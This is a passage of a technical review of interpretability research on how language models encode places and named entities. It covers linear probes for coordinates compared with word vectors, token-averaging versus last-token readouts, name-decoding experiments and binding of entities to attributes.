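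$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \dots\right)$$

The first wave alone explains 61% of the variance in $x$, and the first three explain 83%. A few components therefore give a rough map, but a precise one needs many more. In two dimensions, the theory's bound on the squared error shrinks with the square root of the number of components, so halving the bound takes about four times as many.

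Real places are not evenly spaced, and the world does not wrap around in both directions. Karkada and colleagues therefore calculated the waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states and compared them with the main components of word vectors and of a large language model's activations. All three varied slowly and similarly across the country.

The geometry does not depend on texts that mention two places together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as *ski* occur more often near winter months. They argue that geography works the same way. If so, word vectors could place two French towns close together even if no text mentions both, because both occur with words like *département*.

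### One vector for each place

Averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage because places with the same name share one vector. The vector for "Paris" mixes the French capital with the city in Texas and anyone called Paris. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. The table covers the 5,984 held-out places that have such a vector, and again gives latitude first.

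| Vector for each place | $R^2$ | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 |

The entity vectors have about the same $R^2$ as Pythia and score about 0.11 below Llama-2, but their median error is much worse than that of either model. The measures disagree because $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia's error on a typical city is half that of the entity vectors, so it must make more very large errors to have a similar $R^2$.

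The entity vectors do better still for people. Gurnee and Tegmark had also decoded the year historical figures died, and on that task the entity vectors scored 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and 0.74 for Pythia. The difference from Llama-2-7B was not statistically clear.

### Order within countries

Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations should improve. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so text about them shares the corresponding words. These words give little indication of whether a town is in the north or south of the country.

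The results mostly support this. About 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, so more accurate predictions within countries could raise $R^2$ only slightly. Llama-2's median error is 758 km, well below 2,448 km, but France is about 1,000 km from north to south, so one might expect an error of 758 km from knowing the country and little else. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The replacement removes all variation among predictions within a country, but it also corrects every prediction that had put a place in the wrong country.

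Models' written answers about locations are similarly coarse. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well models connect GPS coordinates with places. The models identified the right country 59% to 97% of the time but the exact city only 1% to 23% of the time.

But one of Barenholtz's tests shows that the activations encode more than the country. Barenholtz removed everything in them that a linear map could predict from the country, which brought $R^2$ down to almost zero, and then fitted a new probe to what was left. Within countries, the new probe's predictions for Llama-2 correlated with the true coordinates at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. An ordinary probe is fitted mostly to the differences between countries, because those dominate its errors, so it understates how much the model encodes about positions within them.

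The word vectors also contain some of the order within countries. When Barenholtz also removed the part that word vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the order within countries remained, so the word vectors do not account for it, at least not linearly. It could come from smaller regions, such as states and provinces, especially since some of the names include these regions.

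The overlap is much larger over the whole map. Word vectors can predict a third or less of the variance in Llama-2's activations, but removing that part cut the probe's $R^2$ from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39.

### Leaving out a continent

If a model had one direction for latitude and another for longitude, a probe fitted on four continents should work on the fifth. Barenholtz tested this by holding out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn. With every source of vectors, the predictions were worse than always giving the average position, which makes $R^2$ negative. It was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors. For places in the Americas, the Llama-2 probe's typical error in longitude was about 150 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Chicago and Central Asia.

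This seems to conflict with Gurnee and Tegmark's results for held-out countries, which their probes placed roughly in the right direction, but holding out a single country is an easier test. A probe trained without France still has examples from Spain, Belgium and Germany, and can place French cities by their resemblance to those. Holding out the Americas leaves almost no examples of far western longitudes.

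The failure rules out a map with two straight axes running across the whole world, but other kinds of map remain possible. If the network encodes positions as waves, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a probe fitted on part of the world learns a combination of those waves that works there but need not work elsewhere. The network could have a good map in its own coordinates, and a linear probe would still need examples from every continent to translate it. Word vectors should fail the test for the same reason, and they do, so the test cannot distinguish them from Llama-2.

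Models that recall places from their training data well may also generalise poorly to new regions. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. They found that giving the coordinates as text worked best for locations in the training data, while a continuous encoding of position worked better in regions held out of training.

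### World model or stored associations

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They concluded that their evidence favoured the second and that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim that a map is a full causal model of the world, and only conjectured that their probes had found part of one.

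Barenholtz does not claim the opposite, only that high accuracy on new places cannot settle the question, because word vectors, which are little more than statistics about words, also predict the positions of new places. This seems right. Barenholtz concedes that Llama-2 has a large and statistically reliable advantage over averaged word vectors, of 0.28 to 0.41 in $R^2$, and that the advantage could reflect either better associations or something different in kind. The control does not address causal evidence, such as the effects of switching off a space neuron. It also includes no model larger than 7 billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark's best results came from one ten times that size.

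The comparison between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is uneven, and Barenholtz doesn't present it as a contest between models of equal capacity. The entity vectors start with the correct identity of each place, which Llama-2 has to work out from a name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset, and the places without an entity vector are harder for every method. But the vectors have only 300 dimensions and were trained on far less text than Llama-2. The number of dimensions matters little here, because Llama-2 still scored 0.86 and 0.87 when reduced to 300 components, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of training data, training objective and architecture. It is best understood as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to produce a blurred map of the world once something has identified each place.

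Those associations may not be superficial. A town's Wikipedia article links to its province, its country and nearby towns, so a vector trained to predict those links learns from facts that editors deliberately recorded. In a comment on jacob_drori's post, the writer gwern notes that people have long extracted this kind of knowledge from word vectors. Gwern adds that, since word vectors contain the same maps, one could conclude either that language models have no world model or that word vectors have a little of one too.

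A clearer case comes from a model that has to use a map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a network trained on sequences of turns from random walks through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a street map from the network's routes, and the map was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues looked at the network's activations instead and found a code for nearly all of the 4,516 intersections. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, there was at least one test case in which changing the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination made the network choose the move that would reach the destination from there. They also found a "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

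The network still made an illegal move on 8.5% of long rides, mostly because its activations sometimes confused one intersection with another. A model can therefore behave wrongly despite having a good internal map, and it may also never use a good map that a probe decodes from it. Beckmann and colleagues draw on two conditions from philosophy for representing the world. The representation's structure must match the world's, and the system must use that structure. Their network meets both conditions. For places in language models, the word-vector control weakens the evidence for the first condition, and the edits by Chen and colleagues are the most direct evidence for the second.

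Predicting the next word about Marseille rarely requires keeping track of position, unlike predicting turns in Manhattan. Barenholtz proposes testing places whose location differs from what their names and the words that usually appear near them would suggest. One example would be a Louisiana town with a French name and French-speaking founders. If a probe of the language model placed the town near the Gulf of Mexico while word vectors shifted its predicted location towards France, that would be better evidence of a map than another accurate prediction for Lyon.

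## Which tokens of the name are read

Gurnee and Tegmark read each place at the last token of its name, whereas Liétard and colleagues averaged over all of the name's tokens. Both methods produce one vector per name, which researchers can fit a probe to. But the average includes tokens that the model processed before it had seen the whole name. In the most direct comparison, averaging made it easier to recover names but harder to recover facts about the entities.

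### What averaging does to a signal

Suppose a name has $n$ tokens and only the activation at the last one contains the country. Write $v$ for the direction that encodes France and $a$ for its strength there. The average over the name is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

and it contains $(a/n)\,v$. If the tokens are *E*, *iff*, *el* and *Tower*, the average holds the direction at a quarter of its strength.

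This case is extreme but plausible because, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out, the model computes the representation of each token before the last from only part of the input.

Dilution from averaging need not by itself change a probe's predictions. If every name has four tokens, and the first three add nothing that varies between names, a probe fitted on the averages can make exactly the same predictions as one fitted on the last tokens, using weights four times as large. A probe fitted on last tokens and then applied to averages lacks this rescaling. A penalty on large weights also limits it. In ridge regression on names with $n$ tokens, the average behaves like the last token with a penalty of $n^2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, which is 16 times larger for four tokens. Retuning the penalty fixes this.

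Differences in name length are harder to fix, because one set of weights can't multiply a two-token name by two and an eight-token name by eight. This may be harmless when the probe chooses between two countries, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change which direction is stronger. It matters more for coordinates. If a probe with no constant term decodes 48° N from a two-token French name, it would decode 24° N from a four-token name at the same latitude.

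Noise is the other obstacle. Suppose each token's activation also varies along $v$ for reasons unrelated to the country, independently and with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging reduces this noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $m$ of the $n$ tokens contain the country at full strength, the ratio of signal to noise in the average is

$$\frac{am/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{a}{\sigma}$$

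compared with $a/\sigma$ for the last token alone. Averaging therefore helps if $m$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. For a four-token name, it doubles the ratio if every token contains the country, makes no difference if two do, and halves the ratio if only the last one does. In practice, tokens from the same sentence share some of their noise, and averaging removes less of it.

*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* describes two ways of adapting language models to produce text embeddings that avoid the problem. SGPT weights tokens in the average by their position. LLM2Vec lets tokens attend to later ones and adapts the model so that plain averaging works well.

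### Texts that differ only in their last token

For one kind of comparison, the effect of averaging is exact. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied probes that judge whether a claim is true. They follow each claim with "Is this claim true?" and then add *Yes* to one copy and *No* to the other. With causal attention, the two copies have identical activations at every token but the last, so everything else cancels when one average is subtracted from the other:

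$$\bar{h}_{\text{Yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{No}} = \frac{h_{\text{Yes}} - h_{\text{No}}}{L}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. On 5,030 short factual claims, the two differences had a cosine similarity of 0.99999, and the ratio of their sizes matched the number of tokens almost perfectly.

Dividing by $L$ mattered because the datasets differ in length. The median prompt had fewer than about 20 tokens for short factual claims and about 195 for film reviews, so averaging made the typical difference about ten times smaller for the reviews. When Gorbett and colleagues switched from the average to the last token, their logistic regression probes became no better at ranking true claims above false ones, but the rate at which pairs of models accepted the same false claim fell from 12.2% to 8.8%. Accepting a claim depends on a threshold as well as a ranking, and a threshold that suits short texts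 may not suit long ones.

The same equation applies to names that differ only at the end. If *York* and *Jersey* are single tokens, "New York" and "New Jersey" share the activation at *New*, so their averages differ by exactly half as much as their last-token activations. The equation doesn't apply to the Eiffel Tower and Tokyo Tower, which differ at the first token. Their averages include a direct record of how each name begins, which the last-token activation may lack.

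### Writing out a name from one vector

Morand and colleagues test how much of a name its last token contains by making the model write the name out. They take the activation at the last token of a name in a news article and feed it back into the same model as if it were an input embedding. Next to it they place a task vector, which acts as an instruction to write the name. The attempt succeeds only if the model reproduces the whole name exactly.

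They train only the task vector and leave the model's weights unchanged. They learn one vector for each layer from 22,449 mentions, adjusting it to make the correct names as probable as possible. For Microsoft's Phi-2 the task vector has 2,560 numbers, far too few to hold the 7,820 different names in the training data. The names must therefore come from the activation and from information already stored in the model's weights. When a random vector replaced the trained one, the model got no names right.

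This mention decoder rebuilt up to 65% of names in the best models, and 64% in Phi-2 at layer 20. Activations from the middle layers worked best. In a second version, the model was also given the original text and could copy the name from it, though it still had to find where the name began. Phi-2's score then rose to 93%.

The difference suggests that the last token often lacks part of the name, which is still available a few tokens back. Morand and colleagues also showed that a single vector has enough room, since they could optimise one from random noise to make the model write almost any name of reasonable length. The last token may lack part of the spelling simply because attention can retrieve it from the earlier tokens.

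As a control, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same articles, each ending at the end of a word, and trained new task vectors. Phi-2 then reproduced only 9% of the sequences without the text and 19% with it. The second figure is surprisingly low, since the model only had to find the last token and copy it along with the two before it. They conclude that language models have specialised mechanisms for names. The result shows that names are easier to handle than arbitrary fragments, but the control didn't include ordinary phrases with natural boundaries, which might do as well as names.

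A name's frequency matters more than its length. Morand and colleagues sorted the names by number of tokens and by how often they occur in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. Common names were much easier to rebuild than rare ones with the same number of tokens. For a common name, the last token in a middle layer was usually enough, as if the whole name were a single item in the vocabulary. Rebuilding a rarer name such as *Mandelbrot* from its last token, *t*, is much harder.

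Some of the failures are informative:

| Name in the article | Name the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon |
| Major | John Major |
| Alba Berlin | Berlin |
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook |
| WARSAW | WAWRZAWA |

Rangoon and Yangon are the same city, so exact matching understates how often the model identified the right entity. Mancini and Mazzone are different Italians from football, and Kim and Lee are different South Korean footballers. For these two pairs, the activation seems to have preserved the person's country and profession but not their name.

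The decoder can also write a name that isn't in the text. Given "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Eiffel Tower" from the last layer at *landmark*. But the logit lens already showed *E* one word earlier, so the decoder may have decoded what the model was about to write.

### Better names, worse countries

Morand and colleagues then tried replacing the raw last-token activation, again in Phi-2, with either the average activation over the name's tokens or a "cleaned" activation, $C(z) = Wz + b$. Here $z$ is the original activation, and they trained $W$ and $b$ to help the model write the name. They also cleaned the averages.

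Both averaging and cleaning improved the recovery of names. The clearest gain was at the input embeddings, before any layer had combined the tokens, where averaging raised the score from 33% to 51%. Averaging input embeddings loses their order, and the model read "ITALY" as "YALIT". The raw last token in the middle layers scored higher, at 64%, so those layers contribute more than an unordered mix of the name's tokens.

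Cleaning had an advantage over averaging here because its matrix has over six million parameters and, unlike the task vector, could memorise some names. This would help with any names that appear in both the training and test articles.

The result reversed when the task was to find a landmark's country. Morand and colleagues took landmarks whose country the model could name correctly and trained a linear map from the landmark's activation to the country's. They passed the map's output to the mention decoder to generate the country's full name. With the raw last token and only 50 training pairs, the decoder produced exactly the right name for 74% of test landmarks. Averaging and cleaning both lowered performance, and tests on other relations, such as a person's native language, gave similar results.

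This 74% isn't comparable with the LRE's 36% for the same relation in GPT-J, because the LRE used fewer examples and had to match only the first token of the answer.

The reversal makes sense if a name's activations contain both its spelling and information about the entity. The spelling is spread over the whole name because each token contributes its own piece, while the information about the entity builds up mainly at the last token. In the earlier formula, $m$ is then close to $n$ for the spelling and may be close to 1 for the country. Averaging over the tokens adds parts of the spelling missing from the last token but dilutes the information about the country.

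Cleaning calls for a different explanation, since it can start from the same last token. If $W$ is invertible, cleaning destroys nothing. Any linear map $Mz + c$ that gives the country from the original activation has an exact equivalent for the cleaned one:

$$Mz + c = MW^{-1}\big(C(z) - b\big) + c$$

But 50 landmarks are too few to determine the whole map when the activations have 2,560 dimensions, and the trained map will tend to rely on directions in which the activations vary a lot. If cleaning shrinks the directions that encode the country because they help little in spelling the name, a map trained on so few examples may miss them. The cleaned condition also used cleaned activations for the countries, which changed what the map had to predict. Averaging should have changed the country vectors much less, because most country names have few tokens. The cleaning result is therefore weaker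 evidence for two kinds of content than the averaging result.

Averaging may do less harm with more training data. Ravfogel and colleagues, who trained on hundreds of subjects for most categories, found little difference between the two readouts. Averaging can even help slightly at the input embeddings, as it did for Barenholtz's place probes.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found something similar for whole sentences. Averages seem to keep useful information about individual words in early layers, but they were no better than the last token for detecting rhetorical questions, and their scores were less stable.

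### Grouping mentions of the same entity

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations group mentions by entity even when several entities share a name or one entity has several names. They used about 165,000 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities.

For each entity, they averaged the activations of all its mentions to get a central point, and then assigned every mention to the nearest such point. Purity is the share of mentions at a point that belong to its most common entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that end up at that entity's own point. The score combines the two:

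$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{purity} \times \text{inverse purity}}{\text{purity} + \text{inverse purity}}$$

If eight of ten mentions of Georgia the country end up at its central point, along with two mentions of the US state, then purity, inverse purity and $F_1$ are all 0.8 for that point.

To measure how ambiguous a name is, they used the entropy of its possible referents,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

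where $p_i$ is the share of mentions that refer to entity $i$. "Ohio" means the state in 198 of 210 cases and the river in the rest, which gives an entropy of about 0.2. "Oxford" is split between the English city (26), its university (13), a town in Mississippi (6) and a parliamentary constituency (6), for an entropy of about 1.2. For entities with several names, they measured how different the spellings are.

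The table gives each model's best layer. The scores summarise $F_1$ over names of increasing difficulty, and the two columns are not comparable.

| Source of the vectors | Ambiguous names | Entities with varied names |
|---|---|---|
| New random vector for each mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One random vector for each name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
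| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The larger models clearly beat static word vectors on both tests. For ambiguous names, random vectors already score 0.67, so a score of 0.8 or 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. For varied names, GPT-2 is only slightly better than FastText. Even the larger models struggle when the names for the same entity are very different. For example, Llama-2-7B scored only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, which was also known as Taugrés.

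In Llama-2-7B, mentions of the two Georgias were mixed together at the input but clearly separated by layer 8. For varied names, the score rose from 0.29 at the input to 0.82 at layer 7, then fell to 0.64 by the last layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with the grouping in later layers.

These scores use only 20 dimensions. In the full 4,096 dimensions, even random vectors scored 0.99, because each mention pulls its entity's central point slightly towards itself, which is enough in a high-dimensional space to make that point the closest one to the mention. Using 20 dimensions reduced the score for random vectors to 0.01, but reduced Llama-2-7B's score over the whole dataset only from 0.93 to 0.91. Sakata and colleagues conclude that a small linear subspace of the early layers contains the information needed to identify entities.

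The evidence for the subspace has a weakness. Its 20 dimensions come from linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled groups, here the entities. The random vectors used as a control were generated directly in 20 dimensions, without that analysis, so they can't show how much of the separation it would produce from noise. FastText vectors, which did go through the analysis, reached 0.85 over the whole dataset, perhaps because most names are not very ambiguous.

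Two further tests connect the grouping to the model's behaviour. In the first, Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when organisations were founded and where they have their headquarters, using several names for each organisation. The most common answer accounted for 71% of responses on average when an organisation's names were similar to each other, and 39% when they were very different, with 20 organisations in each group. Even a small change in the name could change the answer, as when the model dated "Red Crescent Society" to 1934 and "Red Crescent" to 1919.

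In the second, they inserted the activation for a mention into a question about which of two similar entities it referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2-13B chose correctly up to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it was only slightly better at identifying entities whose activations were better separated (a correlation of 0.18).

### Reading the sentence twice

In this study, averaging over the name's tokens gave nearly the same results as taking the last token. The one notable exception was varied names at the input to Llama-2-7B, where the average did better, probably because it captures more of the spelling.

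That near-tie may depend on the method's unusual use of repetition. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice, as in "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris", and read the name in the second copy, so that the model had already processed the full name and the text after it. Even the activation at the first token of "Eiffel Tower" in the second copy could then identify the tower, because the model can attend to the first copy. Repetition could therefore raise $m$ from 1 towards $n$, so that averaging no longer dilutes the signal. The result doesn't show that averaging is harmless for a name the model reads once, as in the landmark experiment.

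### Longer texts and other languages

Outside entity names, the best choice depends on how widely the information is spread through the text. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage, usually 300 to 500 tokens long, to one vector for detecting properties such as an academic tone. The best method, which combines windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a passage with the property above one without it.) For six properties of medium difficulty, its lead was between 0.04 and 0.11. Tone shows in words throughout a passage, so $m$ is large, whereas a landmark's country depends on recognising a short name.

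The best choice of tokens can vary even within one task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics. For social and governance topics, it worked best to take the largest value of each activation component across all the tokens, which preserves a signal that only a few tokens contain.

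The better readout may also differ between languages. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, studied short messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They estimated a direction for sentiment by subtracting the activations of annoyed messages from those of pleased ones. They then scored how closely the directions from two halves of the data agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the directions were unrelated.

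| Model | English, last / average | Hausa, last / average | Yoruba, last / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.19 / 0.35 |
| AfroLlama | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.33 / – |

The last token did better than the average in every model for English and Hausa. For Yoruba, the average did better in two models and worse in one, but none of the three differences was statistically clear. The tokenizers split Yoruba words into about 2.6 to 2.9 tokens, compared with 1.1 for English, but the languages also differ in how much training text the models had, so the results can't show that tokenization is responsible. They also concern the sentiment of whole messages, so at most they are a reason not to assume that an English result for names will hold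 in other languages.

The missing entry shows how length can distort an average. Without a check for length, the procedure would have chosen a layer of AfroLlama where the two halves agreed at 0.94. But at that layer the sentiment direction was almost identical to the direction separating long messages from short ones. A probe for entities could also be distorted by length if, for example, names from one country tend to have more tokens than names from another.

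### Names that suggest the wrong entity

Reading out the last token relies on the model having identified the right entity by the end of the name. Rohweder and colleagues found cases where it apparently hadn't. Their entity lens, which ranks words that an activation promotes, ranked the fragment *whistlebl* first for Rolf Thommessen, who is listed in their data as an actor. They think the model was representing Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words included *Jewish*, *Israel* and *Holocaust*, which they trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned *machining* and *manufacturing*, because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

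Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition and think that the last few tokens of a name largely determine which entity wins. The explanation is convincing for the star and the law firm, where the words are so specific. It is less certain for Sobel, since the model could associate the surname with Jewish people in general without representing any particular rabbi. The mention decoder made similar mistakes, such as turning Guenther Huber into Peter Huber.

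Averaging over the name probably wouldn't solve this problem. It would give more weight to *Rolf*, which might help a decoder spell the name, but the activation at *Rolf* comes before the surname, so it can't contain facts about this particular Rolf. If the model hasn't identified the right person from the two names by the last token, the facts may not be in any of the name's activations. In that case, failing to find his profession with a probe doesn't show that professions are hard to decode. Rohweder and colleagues recommend checking which entity the model associates with each name, to separate mistakes about the subject from failures to decode the relation.

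### Answers that begin with "University"

The choice of token also matters for the object of a relation, because most studies of linear maps score only the first token of the answer. That token can be uninformative, as in the university relation discussed earlier, where 29 of the 69 universities in the data that Rohweder and colleagues used have names beginning with "University".

To see how common this is, they calculated the share of each relation's objects that have the same first token as another object. The share was above 25% for six of the dataset's 47 relations. It was highest for people's mothers (61%), fathers (58%) and universities (45%). For parents, the shared token is usually part of a first name, so a correct first token may be weak evidence of which person the model represents.

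Using more of the model's output vector wouldn't necessarily help. At the last layer, the vector is mainly used to predict the next token, and Rohweder and colleagues note that it may not represent later ones. When the model is about to write *University*, the vector may not yet represent *Chicago*.

Morand and colleagues avoid this problem with a map that predicts the activation at the end of the object's name, after the model has read all of it. The decoder must then write the full name. For "University of Chicago", the target would be the activation at *Chicago*, which should differ from the one at the end of "University of Oxford". But exact matching has the opposite problem, because it can reject correct answers. A map that correctly led to Myanmar's largest city would fail if the decoder wrote "Yangon" and the dataset listed "Rangoon".

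## Reading at other tokens and under other prompts

Every token after a name can attend to it, so information about the Eiffel Tower could spread through the rest of the sentence. A probe might then decode France from the next verb or full stop as easily as from *Tower*. Experimental results on this seem to conflict because some experiments measure what a probe can decode from the later tokens and others measure what the model retrieves from them.

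### Whether the words around a name store the entity

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a person's name given in the prompt, for example by stating that Einstein is my friend and then asking for my friend's name. They used 100 famous people and five such prompts.

Geva and colleagues' knockout blocks attention before the softmax, which shifts the blocked token's weight to the other tokens. In this experiment, He and colleagues instead set the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose the answer position gives a weight of 0.5 to *Einstein*, 0.3 to *friend* and 0.2 to *name*. Blocking *Einstein* before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, while blocking it afterward leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2. With the second method, a wrong answer can't result from extra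 attention to *friend* or *name* at that step.

In the main test, they stopped the answer position from attending to the name but let all the other tokens attend to it. Any information about the name had to reach the answer through those other tokens. Almost all the answers were wrong names or not names at all, so the other tokens do not seem to hold a usable copy of the entity.

The surrounding words still matter. When He and colleagues stopped them from attending to the name but let the answer position attend to it, the model had trouble copying the exact name and almost half the time gave another form of it, such as "George" for Orwell. This resembles the mention decoder's "Yangon" for Rangoon, which kept the identity but changed the spelling. In two of the five prompts, the model often failed altogether. Asked which item in a list was a person's name, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel".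 In those two prompts the answer position no longer attended much to the name, and restoring its attention fixed nearly all the answers, so the context seems to help the answer position attend to the name.

He and colleagues found one exception to the negative result. When they put "a physicist" after "Einstein" and again blocked the answer position from the name, the number of correct answers rose substantially, although most answers were still wrong. Swapping professions between people gave no improvement, and adding "a human" gave hardly any. They conclude that a correct description can store the entity if the two are closely associated.

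They argue that the model could not have guessed the name, because "a physicist" fits Newton as well as Einstein. This is unconvincing because Einstein is an obvious guess for a physicist, and Shakespeare for a writer. Guessing would produce the same pattern, since a correct profession helps, a wrong one misleads, and "a human" barely narrows the options. Running these prompts with the names removed would show how many correct answers are guesses.

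The task also involves copying a name from the prompt, whereas most research on entity associations concerns facts the model has to recall. A later token's representation could encode "in France" without encoding enough to name the Eiffel Tower, and this experiment would not detect that information.

### Two entities in one token

Probes can find information about an entity at tokens well after its name. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) used 10,000 prompts that each describe eight fictional characters. Four sentences about each character imply one of 15 traits, such as patience. They trained a probe on Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stops, after layer 45 of 64, to identify the trait of every character described so far.

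The model might encode a trait one way while the text is describing the character and another way later on. The probe therefore contains several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character $e$ that decides how much to rely on each slot at token $t$:

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t)$$

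Here $W_k$ holds the weights of slot $k$, and $R_e$ those of the router.

Accuracy was nearly perfect on a character's own sentences and still high on the next character's sentences. It then dropped, except for the first character, whose trait remained decodable much later in the passage. One slot had specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.11$), so the model encodes the same trait in different directions depending on whether it belongs to the current or previous character.

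The table gives the accuracy over all characters and tokens.

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

These figures look low because 84 of the 144 predictions for each prompt are about characters before the previous one. Another 28 are about the previous character, and 32 are about the current one. A probe that always got the current character right and otherwise guessed among the 15 traits would score about 27%. If it also always got the previous character right, it would score about 46%. The first two slots score close to these values.

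So a token in a sentence about the Colosseum may still carry information about the Eiffel Tower from the previous sentence. A probe fitted only on current landmarks should pick up little of this information, because the slots for the current and previous landmarks are so different, but a probe fitted on a mixture of tokens might pick up more.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the copy. They gave it lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and replaced the activations at Bob's tokens with ones from a list in which someone else came before Bob. This affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" But when the model had to name the tall character, changing what Bob's tokens encoded about the previous character had no effect, and only changes at the tall character's own tokens affected the answer.

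This largely reconciles the two studies. Later tokens can contain decodable information about an earlier entity, but the model retrieves a name or trait from the entity's own tokens. It uses the copy at later tokens to compare neighbouring entities, for example to detect that two adjacent characters have opposite traits.

This arrangement has limits with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where a single word has to be linked to two people. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about such sentences, although most models were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine these two models' activations, so it is unknown how they do it.

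### Associations that exist only in the prompt

Nothing in training links Alice to being tall, so the model has to get the pairing from the prompt. Researchers call this binding. For example, after "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Japan", the model must keep track of which person lives in which country.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives each pair an arbitrary label, the binding ID. In this example, the activations at *Alice* and *France* would both contain ID 0, and those at *Bob* and *Japan* would both contain ID 1:

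$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = \Gamma_E(\text{Alice}, 0), \qquad Z_{\text{France}} = \Gamma_A(\text{France}, 0)$$

where the functions $\Gamma_E$ and $\Gamma_A$ combine an entity or an attribute with an ID. To answer where Alice lives, the model finds Alice's ID and retrieves the country with the same one. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations of the two attributes, and the model still paired everything correctly. That is what should happen if it looks for a matching ID and ignores where the attribute stands. If one exchanged only the IDs on *France* and *Japan*, the account predicts that the model would place Alice in Japan.

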